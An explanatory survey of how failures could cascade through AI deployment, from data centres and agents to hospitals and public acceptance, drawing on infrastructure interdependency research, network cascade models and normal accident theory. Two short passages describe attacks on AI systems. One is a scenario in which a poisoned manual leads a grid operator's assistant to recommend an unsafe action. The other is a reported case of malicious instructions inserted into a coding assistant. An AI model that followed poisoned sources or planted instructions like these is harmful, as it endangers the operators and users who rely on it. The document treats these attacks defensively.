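# Cascading failure in AI deployment: compute, agents, organisations and public acceptance

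## What a cascading failure in AI deployment would be

A cascading failure starts in one part of a system and causes failures in other parts, which cause more in turn. In an electric grid, for example, a power line trips and its load shifts to neighbouring lines, some of which overload and trip too. The resulting blackout stops trains, telephones and water pumps. In *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures*, the electrical engineer Ian Dobson characterises cascading failure as a process in which each failure weakens the system and makes further failures more likely.

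Artificial intelligence (AI) reaches its users through a chain of four layers that could, in principle, fail in the same way. Compute supply consists of the chips, data centres, electricity and cloud services on which AI models run. Agent systems are programs that use those models to do work. Organisations such as hospitals and banks rearrange jobs and procedures around the agents. Public acceptance is the willingness of voters, neighbours and customers to tolerate the other three layers. Researchers call this acceptance a social licence where it goes beyond legal permission. A link is one layer's dependence on another, through which a failure can pass.

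### The links, seen from a hospital

A hospital might use AI agents to schedule nurses, summarise patients' charts and prepare discharges. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model works through a task step by step and operates other software, for example to look up a record, send a message or book a bed. The hospital would rent access to the model from a developer, which might in turn rent computers from a cloud provider, a company that sells the use of its machines over the internet. Those machines would be in a data centre, perhaps in another state, that houses thousands of computers with their power and cooling equipment.

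*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, describes the twelve-hour night shift of a fictional nurse based on the experiences of real nurses. She deals with at least eight kinds of AI and corrects AI-written summaries and orders. She had asked not to work that shift, but after a week of trying she had found nobody on the staff who could override the scheduling system.

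Suppose the distant data centre loses power. The model and the agents that depend on it stop working, so nurses go back to reading whole charts and discharges are delayed. If patients are harmed, newspapers report it. Residents elsewhere who already dislike a planned data centre gain an argument against it, and a county board refuses the permit. Some years later, compute is scarcer than it would otherwise have been. Each step in this hypothetical needs its own evidence.

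Agents can also be wrong while they keep running. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, imagine an electricity operator whose AI assistant draws on manuals and incident tickets. An attacker alters one of those sources, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a tired operator accepts it. Other tools then reuse the wrong information. No computer has gone down, so nothing prompts anyone to switch to a backup.

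| Link | What passes along it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity to data centres (inside compute supply) | Loss of power | Seconds, longer where batteries and generators hold |
| Compute to agents | Failed or slow requests to the model | Seconds to minutes |
| Agents to organisations | Stopped work, or wrong results that staff act on | Minutes to days |
| Organisations to public opinion | News of harm, anger over jobs or service | Days to months |
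| Public opinion to compute | Refused permits, new laws | Months to years |
| Money, between any of the layers | Lost revenue, falling share prices, withdrawn loans | Hours for share prices, years for construction |

These times are order-of-magnitude estimates, inferred from how each link works. At the slow end, *The Invisible Backbone*, a policy paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, puts the time to permit and build new high-voltage lines at about a decade.

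The stages run on different timescales, which limits how a failure can spread. An outage that lasts an afternoon is over long before a planning board meets, so only something longer-lasting, such as distrust, a lawsuit or a new rule, can carry the failure across the last link. A failure can also spread more directly through payments. The hospital's fees help to pay the model's developer, which pays the cloud provider, which borrows to build data centres. If enough customers cancel, lenders may stop financing data centres even without any protest or vote.

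### Four kinds of dependence

Engineers sort such links using a scheme from *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001). *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis* (Lewis and Petit) calls it the most widely used scheme in homeland security. Penn State World Campus reprints the definitions and original examples for a course on health care systems.

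- **Physical.** One system needs the material output of another, as a coal-fired power station needs the railway that brings its coal. A data centre needs electricity in this way. The dependence can run in both directions: ARI warns that if large data centres disconnect suddenly during a grid disturbance, the loss of so much load can destabilise a regional power system.
- **Cyber.** One system needs information that reaches it through computers and networks. The hospital's agents need the model's replies. A data centre with its generators running is still useless to the hospital if someone cuts its fibre-optic cables.
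- **Geographic.** One local event can disturb several systems because they stand close together. Rinaldi and his co-authors picture a bridge that carries a power line and a communications cable. ARI points out that fibre and transmission lines often share corridors, so a storm or a careless digger can cut both of a data centre's lifelines.
- **Logical.** One system depends on another through any other mechanism, usually human decisions. Cheap petrol, for example, fills the roads with holidaymakers. A county board that refuses a data centre after a hospital scandal would be a logical link, and so would a bank that withdraws a loan.

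The classes can overlap. Lewis and Petit also distinguish dependences by how direct they are. A first-order dependence is on a direct supplier, and a second-order dependence is on something the supplier needs. The hospital may know exactly how long its own generators last, yet a blackout a thousand kilometres away can stop its agents.

Public opinion, permits and money fall into the logical class, which is the least developed of the four. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, complain that analysts treat it as a catch-all for "human factors" and rarely include it in their assessments. They cite a 2006 survey from Idaho National Laboratory that put public opinion, confidence and fear in a separate "societal" class. Engineering is therefore far more help in tracing how a power station failure affects a hospital than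 how the hospital's problems then affect a planning board's decisions.

### Propagation, common cause and coincidence

A cascade is only one reason several things might fail together. In a cascade, a failure propagates along a link from one part to another. In a common-cause failure, several parts fail because of one shared cause, and none of them brings down another. In a coincidence, the failures have separate causes but overlap in time. Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues (2016), in *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures*, also distinguish escalating failures, in which one disruption worsens an independent one or delays its repair.

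A case from Rome in 2004 shows propagation clearly. A broken pipe flooded a large telecommunications centre. The water knocked out the main power supply, kept the backup generators from starting and damaged the batteries. Fiumicino airport then closed check-in and baggage services, banks and post offices ran late, and the electricity distributor lost its remote monitoring and control. These services were disrupted because they depended on the telecommunications centre, not because the water reached them. Fraunhofer's *Common Cause Failure* describes a different kind of case, in which a collapsed bridge blocks ships and road traffic and breaks gas, power and telephone lines. The collapse causes each of these failures directly, so each would have happened even if the others had not.

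Several observations help to tell the three apart:

- Timing. Under propagation the supplier fails first, and the delay fits the link. Parts that fail from a common cause can go down in any order.
- Exposure. Propagation spares those who do not use the failed part or who have a working substitute. A common cause also strikes parts that have no dealings with one another, provided they share the exposure.
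- Repair. If restoring the first part brings back the second, the failure probably propagated. Two parts that each need their own repair may have failed from a common cause or by coincidence.
- Frequency. If three services each had an incident on one day in ten, independently, all three would have one on the same day about once in a thousand days. Triple failures much more frequent than that would suggest a connection. It might be a weak one, since heavy use and software updates both cluster on working days.

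On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok failed within the same few hours. Outages of single services are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the companies' explanations. OpenAI reported a routing error that began at about 7:43 a.m. Pacific time. OpenAI applied a fix at about 8:17, but there was a second period of errors later. Anthropic cited an infrastructure issue whose effects ended by 9:16. SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its compute centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners".

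A critical blog post, The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026), gives two ways the failures might be connected. The services rely on the same few clouds and delivery networks, which would make a common cause possible. Or users locked out of one service may have moved to another and overloaded it, which would be propagation. The post also reports that Claude's Sonnet model kept working while its Opus model returned errors, and that existing sessions often survived. These facts fit poorly with a total collapse of shared infrastructure.

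OpenAI's routing error looks like a separate fault, unless unusual traffic triggered it. SpaceXAI's apology is good evidence that the failure spread from Memphis to the unnamed firms that rent computers there. Exact starting times for all three outages, the names of those firms, and a count of the requests that reached Claude after ChatGPT failed would resolve much of the remaining uncertainty. Without that information, CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* seems right to leave open both coincidence and an unseen shared dependency.

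### Damping

Damping is whatever makes a failure shrink as it passes along a link. The simplest kind is spare capacity, such as batteries and generators at the data centre, idle servers at the cloud provider, or an extra nurse on the ward. How much it helps depends on how long it lasts. According to ARI, most AI data centres keep only short-term backup power, which covers a brief grid fault but not a long one.

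A substitute does the same work in another way. The hospital might keep a contract with a second model provider, make sure that its nurses can still work without the agents, or run agents on its own machines. Scale AI, a US company, launched five such on-site agents for hospital operations in November 2026 (Cross, 2026, *Scale AI Launches Five On-Premises Hospital AI Agents*). They remove the dependence on a distant data centre but add a dependence on the hospital's own power, equipment and technicians.

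Substitutes and spares work only if they do not share the weakness of what they replace. In Rome, the same water disabled the main supply and both backups. Customers who planned to switch from ChatGPT to Claude on 3 September had a similar problem, and The AI Downside notes that they have no reliable way to check in advance whether two services depend on the same equipment. Organisations are also unaware of some of their dependences. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes unauthorised AI agents as a growing security problem for hospitals, and a hospital cannot arrange a fallback for an agent it does not know about.

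Repair limits harm by ending the failure before its effects build up. How much harm it prevents depends on how the harm grows, and Stergiopoulos and colleagues give formulas for slow, steady and rapid growth. Suppose an outage would reach 8 on their nine-point scale of harm after a full day. Restoring service after three hours would stop the harm at about 3.5 if it grows slowly at first, as with a late discharge, or at about 5.5 if most of it comes early, as with a missed alarm.

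Designers can also limit the damage a failure does when it reaches their system. Sandle (2026), in *When banking AI meets cloud failure*, argues that banks must keep their AI systems under control when the infrastructure around them breaks, as well as keeping their models accurate. A payment agent that loses its connection halfway through a transfer should stop in a known state and hand over to a person. Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", in which an agent has narrow permissions, a person approves important actions, and staff can undo what the agent has done. These limits help against wrong answers as well as outages.

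### Tightly linked or loosely joined

Some analysts think these links already make AI deployment fragile as a whole. A handful of companies build the general-purpose models on which thousands of products run, and ARI argues that a flaw in one model can therefore reach many users at once. It cites an attack in July 2025, when someone slipped malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The code failed to run only because it contained a syntax error.

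Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, add that failures travel in both directions. They divide the technology into eleven levels, from hardware to groups of agents. A brief power loss at the bottom can corrupt basic software and disrupt coordination between agents at the top, while poor reasoning by agents can put extra strain on the machines below. Thapa and colleagues think that shared models and synchronised automation may let failures spread along paths that a map of cables and pipes would not show. Most of this is inferred from how the systems are structured, along with invented scenarios and a few near misses. It establishes that the paths exist but gives little evidence of how often a failure travels the whole length of one.

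The opposite case rests on counts of past incidents. In *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures*, van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2011) analysed news reports of infrastructure incidents and found that cascades were not rare, but most stopped quickly. The cascades also followed a small number of one-way paths around energy and telecommunications, rather than a wide web of unknown dependences. Stergiopoulos and colleagues, summarising this kind of evidence, add that a failure rarely affects infrastructure four or five steps away. On this view, the layers of AI deployment are loosely connected. Operators notice a fault, switch to an alternative and make repairs, so an outage at a data centre affects only its customers.

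That record deserves more weight than the scenarios for the fast links because it describes actual infrastructure failures. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the incidents date from before hospitals rented language models, and newspapers would be unlikely to report a permit refused three years after a scandal as part of the same failure. The one-way pattern is also only partly reassuring. Data centres depend on energy and telecommunications, the two usual sources of cascades, so they will keep receiving failures from them. Whether AI becomes a third source depends on how many organisations come to need it hour to hour and how many of those can still do the work another way.

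AI deployment as a whole would be fragile only if enough of a failure also came back to compute supply, through public opinion or money, to start another round. Modellers call the returning share the loop gain, and there is no figure for it in the scenarios or the incident counts.

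## Mathematical models of cascades between dependent systems

Mathematical models show when a failure dies out and when it keeps spreading. They differ mainly in what makes a part fail. A part may lose contact with the rest of its network, follow its neighbours, take on too much load, or receive too little from a supplier. Researchers built these models to study power grids, fashions and national economies, so the results apply to AI only where the same mechanism operates.

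### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) presents the best-known model. It has two networks, for example one of power stations and one of the computers that control them. Each station or computer is a node. Links within each network are random, with every pair of nodes equally likely to be linked. Each station is also paired with exactly one computer. The station needs the computer for control and the computer needs the station for electricity, so if one fails, the other does too.

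A node must also belong to its network's giant component, the largest connected cluster. Smaller fragments stop working. The cascade then runs as follows:

1. A random share of the stations fails, and their partner computers fail with them.
2. The station network breaks into one large cluster and some fragments. The fragments fail, along with their partner computers.
3. The computers have a different pattern of links, so these losses cut off further computers, which take their stations down.
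4. The pruning goes back and forth until both networks have no fragments left, or until nothing works.

Let k be the average number of links per node, p the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, and P the share still working at the end. For two large random networks with the same k,

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

The expression 1 − e^(−kP) is the chance that a node has at least one link to the working cluster. It is squared because a pair survives only if the station and the computer each have such a link in their own network. The equation for a single network is the same but without the square.

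P = 0 always solves the equation, but a positive solution exists only if p is at least 2.4554/k. At that threshold, a slightly larger initial loss drops the working share from 1.2564/k to zero. In a single network, the working share shrinks smoothly to zero as p falls to 1/k. The table gives the solutions for k = 4, where the two coupled networks collapse once the initial loss passes about 38.6%.

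| Nodes lost at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, two coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |

After an initial loss of 40%, the collapse takes fifteen rounds. The formulas of Buldyrev and colleagues give 53% of the pairs still working after the first round of pruning and 43% after the second. The losses then slow, with 39%, 36%, 34%, 33%, 31% and 30% left after the next six rounds, before speeding up again until no pairs remain. In their review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020), who include two of the original modellers, point out that a small repair effort could stop the cascade during this slow stretch.

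Coupling also removes an advantage of networks with hubs, which are nodes with very many links. Hubs hold a single network together when nodes fail at random, because a random failure rarely hits one. In the coupled model, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network, which can fail early and make the hub fail too. For a given average number of links per node, a more uneven distribution of links makes the coupled system more fragile.

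### Why weaker coupling makes the collapse gradual

The sudden jump comes from the square in the equation. When P is small, 1 − e^(−kP) is close to kP, so the right-hand side is close to pk²P². If the working cluster halves, its support falls to a quarter. A small cluster therefore cannot sustain itself, and the system has no stable state between a large working share and none. In a single network, support only halves when the cluster halves, so small clusters can persist.

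Suppose some nodes have their own supply, like a server with an emergency generator. Such a node needs a link to the working cluster in its own network but no partner in the other. Its support falls in proportion to P rather than P². If enough nodes are independent, they keep a small cluster working and the collapse becomes gradual. In simulations with 50,000 nodes, Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, show that the system broke down abruptly when 80% of the nodes depended on the other network but declined smoothly when 10% did.

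According to Valdez and colleagues, making the most connected nodes independent by giving them a fallback protects the system much better than doing the same for nodes chosen at random. The hospital would therefore keep a manual procedure for the bed list, which every ward consults, before creating one for a rarely used report.

The results above are for networks in which a link can join any two nodes, and they can be less reassuring when location limits the links. Valdez and colleagues also review models of two square grids, where nodes link only to their neighbours within a grid but can depend on nodes in the other. If the nodes that depend on each other lie at random distances, the collapse is abrupt, however few of them there are. If they lie within about eight grid steps of each other, it is gradual. With longer dependences, a local disaster above a certain size can spread until it destroys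 both grids, and that critical size is no larger for larger grids. Data centres, substations and cables have fixed locations, so a model without distances may understate the damage from a regional event.

### Following the neighbours

People and organisations often change course because others have done so. Watts (2002) modelled such choices in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*. Each node in the network has two options, such as keeping a product or dropping it. All nodes begin with the same option, and a node switches permanently once the fraction of its neighbours that have switched reaches a set threshold.

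As an invented example, suppose that each county bans data centres once at least 18% of the counties it watches have done so. A single ban is then enough to make a county follow if it watches five others (20%), but not if it watches six (about 17%). Watts calls a node vulnerable if one neighbour's adoption is enough to make it adopt too, and stable otherwise.

A single ban can spread widely only if the vulnerable counties form a connected cluster that runs through the whole network. This requires the average of k(k − 1) over all nodes, counting stable nodes as zero, to exceed the average of k, where k is a node's number of neighbours. In effect, each newly tipped node must tip more than one other on average. Once the vulnerable cluster has tipped, stable nodes have several tipped neighbours and tip as well. In the simulations, a cascade that got this far usually spread to almost the entire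 connected network.

Adding links first helps such a cascade spread, then hinders it. A network with fewer than about one link per node is too fragmented for anything to spread far, but when nodes have many links, one neighbour's choice has little effect on each node. The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) gives the approximate condition that, when nodes have similar numbers of links, a large cascade is possible only if the threshold is below 1 divided by the average number of links per node.

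A network close to the upper limit of connection can appear stable and still have a large cascade. Nearly every shock dies out at once because it meets stable nodes. In one set of 1,000 trials with an average of 6.14 links per node, only one shock set off a large cascade, which spread to the whole network. Nothing distinguished that shock from the others in advance. Most cascades in the incident counts by van Eeten and colleagues stopped quickly, but this does not rule out a rare long one. It does not show that one is likely either, since a stable network would produce the same record.

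Large cascades become possible in a wider range of networks when thresholds vary more from node to node, because well-connected nodes can then have low thresholds. More variation in the number of links per node narrows that range. Even in such a network, near the limits of the range, a node with ten times the average number of links is about ten times as likely as an average node to set off a large cascade.

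### Taking on a failed neighbour's load

Overload is one possible link between the AI outages of 3 September 2026. In 2002, Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, modelled how overload spreads. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest route, and a node's load is the number of routes that pass through it. Each node has a capacity of

C = (1 + α)L

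where L is its normal load and α its spare margin. An α of 0.2 means 20% to spare. When a node fails, traffic takes new routes, and any node pushed above its capacity fails too. That diverts more traffic, and the process repeats.

The outcome depends heavily on which node fails first. Motter and Lai simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few hubs carry much of the traffic. When each node could carry 20% more than its normal load, removing the busiest node disabled or disconnected more than 3,000 others. Even when each could carry twice its normal load, the network lost over a fifth of its nodes after one of the busiest was removed. Removing a random node usually did little, because most nodes carry little traffic. In a network where every node had three links, neither kind of removal caused a cascade, even with only 5% spare capacity.

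The same percentage of spare capacity can cover the loss of a small provider but not the loss of a dominant one. Suppose three AI providers carry 60, 30 and 10 units of work, and each has spare capacity equal to 20% of its load. If the smallest provider fails, the other two have 18 spare units, enough to absorb its 10. If the largest fails, the other two have only 8 spare units, and 52 of the 60 displaced units cannot be absorbed.

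Two details make this model harder to apply to AI services. First, a provider can turn away new requests, which keeps its own service up but leaves the displaced customers without one. Second, the order in which overloaded parts fail affects how often a model produces very large failures. Valdez and colleagues compare two kinds of power-grid model. Those that remove one overloaded line at a time produce blackouts of every size, with larger ones steadily rarer. Those that remove all overloaded parts at once produce mostly small or very large blackouts, with few in between.

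### The input-output model

Most failures are partial. A cloud provider may lose a tenth of its capacity and keep serving most of its customers. The inoperability input-output model handles such cases by adapting a method from economics. The economist Wassily Leontief described an economy as a set of industries that buy from one another, with each industry's purchases in fixed proportion to its output. Haimes and Jiang turned this round in 2001 to follow losses instead of purchases, in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*. Their equation is

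q = Aq + c

Here q lists the inoperability of each sector, which is the share of its planned output that it fails to produce. The list c gives the losses a disaster causes directly. Each entry in the table A shows how much of one sector's loss passes to another. An entry of 0.5 means that a 10% loss in the supplier causes a 5% loss in the customer. Aq therefore gives the losses passed on from other sectors.

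Analysts usually use the model to compare ways of limiting a disaster. *Risk Assessment and Management for National Interdependent Infrastructure and Economic Systems* (Haimes, 2006) describes a study of a hypothetical nuclear explosion high above the north-eastern United States. The electromagnetic pulse would damage the power system and other electronics. Restoring electricity in 30 days instead of 60 would save about $12 billion, and restoring the damaged equipment in the other sectors equally fast would save about $8 billion. The model's coefficients came from US government records of trade between industries.

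No such records cover the four layers of AI deployment, so the numbers in the following example are invented. Arrange the layers in a ring, in which compute supply affects agent systems, agents affect organisations, organisations affect public acceptance, and public acceptance affects compute supply. Let the four links have strengths of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The loop gain is their product:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.024

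Suppose compute supply directly loses 10% of its planned output. The first trip round the ring adds 0.024 times that loss, the second adds 0.024 times the first addition, and so on. For a direct loss c and a loop gain g, the total loss is c/(1 − g), which here is 10%/(1 − 0.024), or 10.2%. The table compares this with a ring in which every link has a strength of 0.9 and the loop gain is 0.656.

| Layer | Loss with links of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 | Loss with every link at 0.9 |
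|---|---|---|
| Compute supply | 10.2% | 29.1% |
| Agent systems | 8.2% | 26.2% |
| Organisations | 4.1% | 23.6% |
| Public acceptance | 0.8% | 21.2% |

In the weaker ring, agents and organisations suffer real losses, but almost nothing returns to compute. Harm to several layers therefore does not show that losses are feeding back through the system. The 10% loss would grow to a complete loss only if the loop gain reached 0.9, which requires an average link strength of about 0.97. At a gain of 1 or more, the equation has no meaningful steady solution, and losses grow until some layer fails completely.

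Because the gain is the product of the link strengths, halving any one link in the strong ring cuts the compute loss from 29.1% to 14.9%. The choice of link still matters for the other systems. If hospitals halve their dependence on agents, they also reduce their own losses, whereas a calmer public does little for a hospital whose agents have stopped.

Shortcuts between systems also strengthen the feedback. Adding a direct financial link of 0.3 (another invented figure) from organisations to compute supply in the weaker ring raises the share that returns to compute from 0.024 to 0.144. The 10% loss then grows to 11.7%, which is still modest, but the shortcut carries five times as much back as the route through public opinion.

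The equation leaves out time. It gives the losses after every effect has spread, which makes sense only if the original failure lasts that long. Haimes lists this among the model's limits, together with its assumptions that effects are proportional and that customers cannot switch to substitutes. *Risk Analysis in Interdependent Infrastructures* (Haimes, Santos and colleagues, 2008) describes a dynamic version in which each sector recovers at its own rate. *Dynamic Inoperability Input Output Modeling of a System of Systems* (2025) extends that version to infrastructures that can be in several states of partial failure.

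### Checking the models against power grids

Power grids are the best place to test cascade models, because engineers know the physics and have detailed maps. Researchers can't cut off a real grid as an experiment, so they compare simple models with more realistic simulations.

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, compared topological models, which use only the pattern of links, with simulations of power flow for 40 areas of the eastern US grid and a standard test network. They removed up to ten nodes at a time, either at random or by targeting nodes that were busy, well connected or lightly used. For each case, they calculated a topological measure, the number of generators the remaining nodes could still reach, and then simulated the flow of electricity, the overloads that followed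 and the resulting blackout.

In both approaches, targeted attacks did more harm on average than random failures, but the results for individual cases matched poorly. The correlation between lost connections and blackout size was 0.477 overall and 0.21 for random failures, where 1 would be a perfect match. Many disturbances that cut less than 10% of the connections produced very large blackouts. The simulations also contradicted a widely reported claim, from another topological model, that attacks on lightly used nodes could be especially damaging. Removing the ten busiest nodes blacked out 72% of demand on average, compared with 5% for the ten least used.

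When a power line fails, its current shifts to every parallel path, so the next line to overload may be far away. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) notes that successive failures in the western US blackout of 1996 were often hundreds of miles apart. The paper compares a simulation of power flow with Watts's rule, under which failure spreads only between neighbours, on five types of network. Both ranked the types in almost the same order of robustness, but the power-flow simulation showed the grid to be far more fragile. Simple models may therefore be more useful for identifying weaker designs than for predicting how much damage a particular failure will do.

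The coupled-network model has a similar problem with its leading example, the Italian blackout of September 2003. Havlin and colleagues describe the blackout as failures passing back and forth between power stations and the communication network that controls them. Korkali and colleagues cite reports that communication failures prolonged the blackout by slowing the restoration of power, which is different from making it spread. Valdez and colleagues accept that the model does not apply directly to a grid and its control system. In the model, a smaller piece that separates from the rest of the network fails. In a real grid, that piece can keep running if it has its own generators, and operators sometimes split a grid on purpose to stop a cascade.

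### When more connection lowers the risk

In the coupled-network model, a link to another network can only do harm. Real links usually exist because they are useful, and some of them help to stop failures. Korkali and colleagues tested this on a model of the Polish power grid with 2,383 nodes and a communication network to match. Where a power node has a working connection to the control centre, operators can see overloads and reduce supply or demand before more lines fail. The study compared three versions of the dependence:

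- Communication nodes have reliable batteries and never fail for lack of power.
- Communication nodes become more likely to fail as the local power loss grows, because their batteries are limited.
- Communication nodes can fail for lack of power, and any power node that loses its communication link shuts down at once.

With the reliable or the limited batteries, the grid became steadily more robust as more nodes gained a communication link. Extra links did harm only with immediate shutdown, which engineers design real systems to avoid. Under the rule of Buldyrev and his co-authors, the same network was most robust with no coupling at all. An earlier version, *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014), concludes that designers should keep a link's useful function but block the failures it can carry, for instance by fitting batteries to traffic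 signals on important roads.

Connections can also help by sharing load. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, modelled load as grains of sand falling on random nodes. A node that collects too many grains topples and passes one to each neighbour, which may topple in turn. They joined two networks of 2,000 nodes each and varied the share of nodes linked to the other network. As that share rose from 0.1% to about 7.5%, the chance that a cascade would topple more than half of a given network fell by about 70%, because the other network absorbed the excess. Beyond that point the chance rose again, because more links let cascades spread from the other network and increased the total load in the system.

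In the sandpile model, each added link between the two networks made the largest cascades across the combined system slightly larger, even while each network was becoming safer on its own. The best arrangement for one network was therefore not the best for both together. When the networks had unequal capacity, the smaller one was safest with fewer links than the larger one. Two cloud providers that agreed to take each other's overflow might face the same conflict. However, the model has no contracts or prices, and its figure of 7.5% should not be used as a target.

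These results refute the general claim that more interdependence must mean more risk, but they come from simulations, so they do not prove that real links make systems safer. A single AI tool can both reduce risk and add to it. A hospital's agents may help staff find free beds elsewhere when one ward loses power, but they add to the danger if their own failure stops the ward from admitting anyone.

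### Organisations and publics adapt

Valdez and colleagues say that physicists' models show possible mechanisms but don't predict how particular systems will behave. The models are further from reality for organisations and publics than for power grids, because people change the rules while a cascade is under way.

The rule that every node must belong to the largest cluster does not apply to most organisations. A hospital can treat patients without a link to the majority of other hospitals. One-to-one dependence is equally unrealistic, because thousands of organisations may use one AI model and one organisation may use several. The failure of a widely used AI model would affect its users in a single step, without the repeated pruning that produces the dramatic collapse. An AI model that kept running but gave wrong answers would require different mathematics again, because every node would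 appear to be working.

The assumption that failures are permanent is also a poor fit. *Recovery of Interdependent Networks* (Di Muro, La Rocca and colleagues, 2016) added repair to the coupled-network model. In each round, failed nodes next to the largest working cluster had some chance of recovering. If that chance was above a critical value, the cascade stopped and the whole system recovered; otherwise, it collapsed despite the repairs. Organisations repair themselves in this way when staff return to manual work or a manager signs a contract with another provider. Valdez and colleagues report that, in models where a node needs enough active neighbours to function, a system can remain mostly failed even after the conditions that caused the failure have eased.

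Adaptation changes the coefficients of the input-output model too. Suppose that after one bad outage the organisations in the weaker ring cut their dependence on agents from 0.5 to 0.25. The next 10% compute loss would then reduce their output by 2.0% instead of 4.1%. Dependence could also rise gradually in quiet years, if staff forget how to work without the agents. A coefficient measured before a crisis may therefore be wrong when the crisis comes. Haimes and colleagues describe damping that fixed coefficients would not capture, in which refineries that relied less on Gulf of Mexico oil could more easily obtain crude from other regions after hurricanes Katrina and Rita.

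Watts's model comes closest to describing publics, since people respond to what others think and do. But its cascades start from one small local shock and unfold at once. *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019), a review of data on human behaviour, describes cases where thresholds matter but a new behaviour spreads widely by another route, such as many people taking it up independently. National news would have a similar effect because it reaches every county at the same time, so several counties might ban data centres for a shared reason without copying one another. People can also change their minds, which Watts's rule does not allow.

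Public acceptance fits the input-output model worst, because it has no planned output from which to calculate a percentage loss. The direction of its effect is also uncertain. A failure of AI services might turn voters against data centres, or a shortage might persuade them to allow more. In the second case, the last link of the ring, from public acceptance to compute supply, would be negative and would offset part of the original loss. If every link had a strength of 0.9, a 10% compute loss would shrink to 6% with a negative last link, but grow to 29% with a positive one.

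## Theories of accidents, public reaction and civilisational risk

A cascade model needs a list of links and some idea of their strength. Nobody has such a list for organisations or publics, so researchers who study them work mostly from case histories of events such as reactor meltdowns, ferry capsizings and towns turning against mines. The resulting theories don't quantify how far a failure will spread, but they help explain why people so often fail to stop one.

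### Normal accidents

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, came close to a disastrous release of radioactivity. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article in which the sociologist Perrow condenses his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, traces the accident to four failures. Three of them had happened before, and staff could easily have handled any one alone. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse. Over half the core melted, and the rest might have melted too if a newcomer had not seen what was wrong about two hours in.

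Perrow calls this a system accident, or normal accident. "Normal" means that the possibility comes with the design, however rare the accident may be. Two properties make a system prone to it:

- Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. It grows when one part serves several functions, when processes feed back on themselves, and when instruments show the state of the system only indirectly. The opposite is a linear system, such as an assembly line.
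- Tight coupling is a lack of slack. The process cannot wait, its steps have a fixed order, and substitutes exist only where designers provided them.

Perrow's chart crosses the two properties, with examples in each cell:

| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing | Universities |

System accidents belong in the top right cell, where complexity causes unexpected failures and tight coupling spreads them before anyone understands them. Engineers may be unable to stop a dam from failing, but they can see what is happening because the system is simple. Unexpected problems are common in a university, but its loose coupling lets it find another teacher or reverse a bad decision.

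A hospital's AI agents are complex in this sense if several share one model and each works from another's output. How tightly they are coupled depends on the task, since a discharge letter can wait until morning, unlike a change to a drip. The chart is therefore more useful for sorting particular uses of AI than for classifying AI as a whole.

Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are also hard to manage. Tightly coupled systems need central control, because only the top of the organisation sees the whole system and there is no time to consult. But in a complex system, only the people near a fault can work out an unexpected interaction, so they need the discretion to act on their own. Perrow doubts that an organisation can have both, and recommends that society redesign, shrink or abandon the systems that could kill hundreds at once.

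Perrow narrowed the scope of his theory after the turn of the year 2000. Many computers could not handle the new date, and some people feared that their errors would combine into a worldwide accident. Some cash machines, power plants and traffic lights did fail, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow credits the repairs made beforehand, but also concludes that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. The theory suits single, hard-wired systems, which may be only loosely connected to others. On that reading, a normal accident within one agent system is far more plausible than one that spreads from a data centre to a planning board.

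### Safeguards that add risk

Safeguards such as a spare part, a second alarm or another person to check can backfire. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. In 1986, managers launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather partly because they trusted a backup seal to hold if the main one failed, but the main seal's failure caused the backup to fail too. On an L-1011 airliner flying out of Miami, all three engines lost oil pressure because mechanics had made the same mistake on each.

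The psychologist James Reason adds that layers of defence make a system opaque to the people who control it. If a safeguard compensates for a fault without alerting them, they may not learn that the fault exists.

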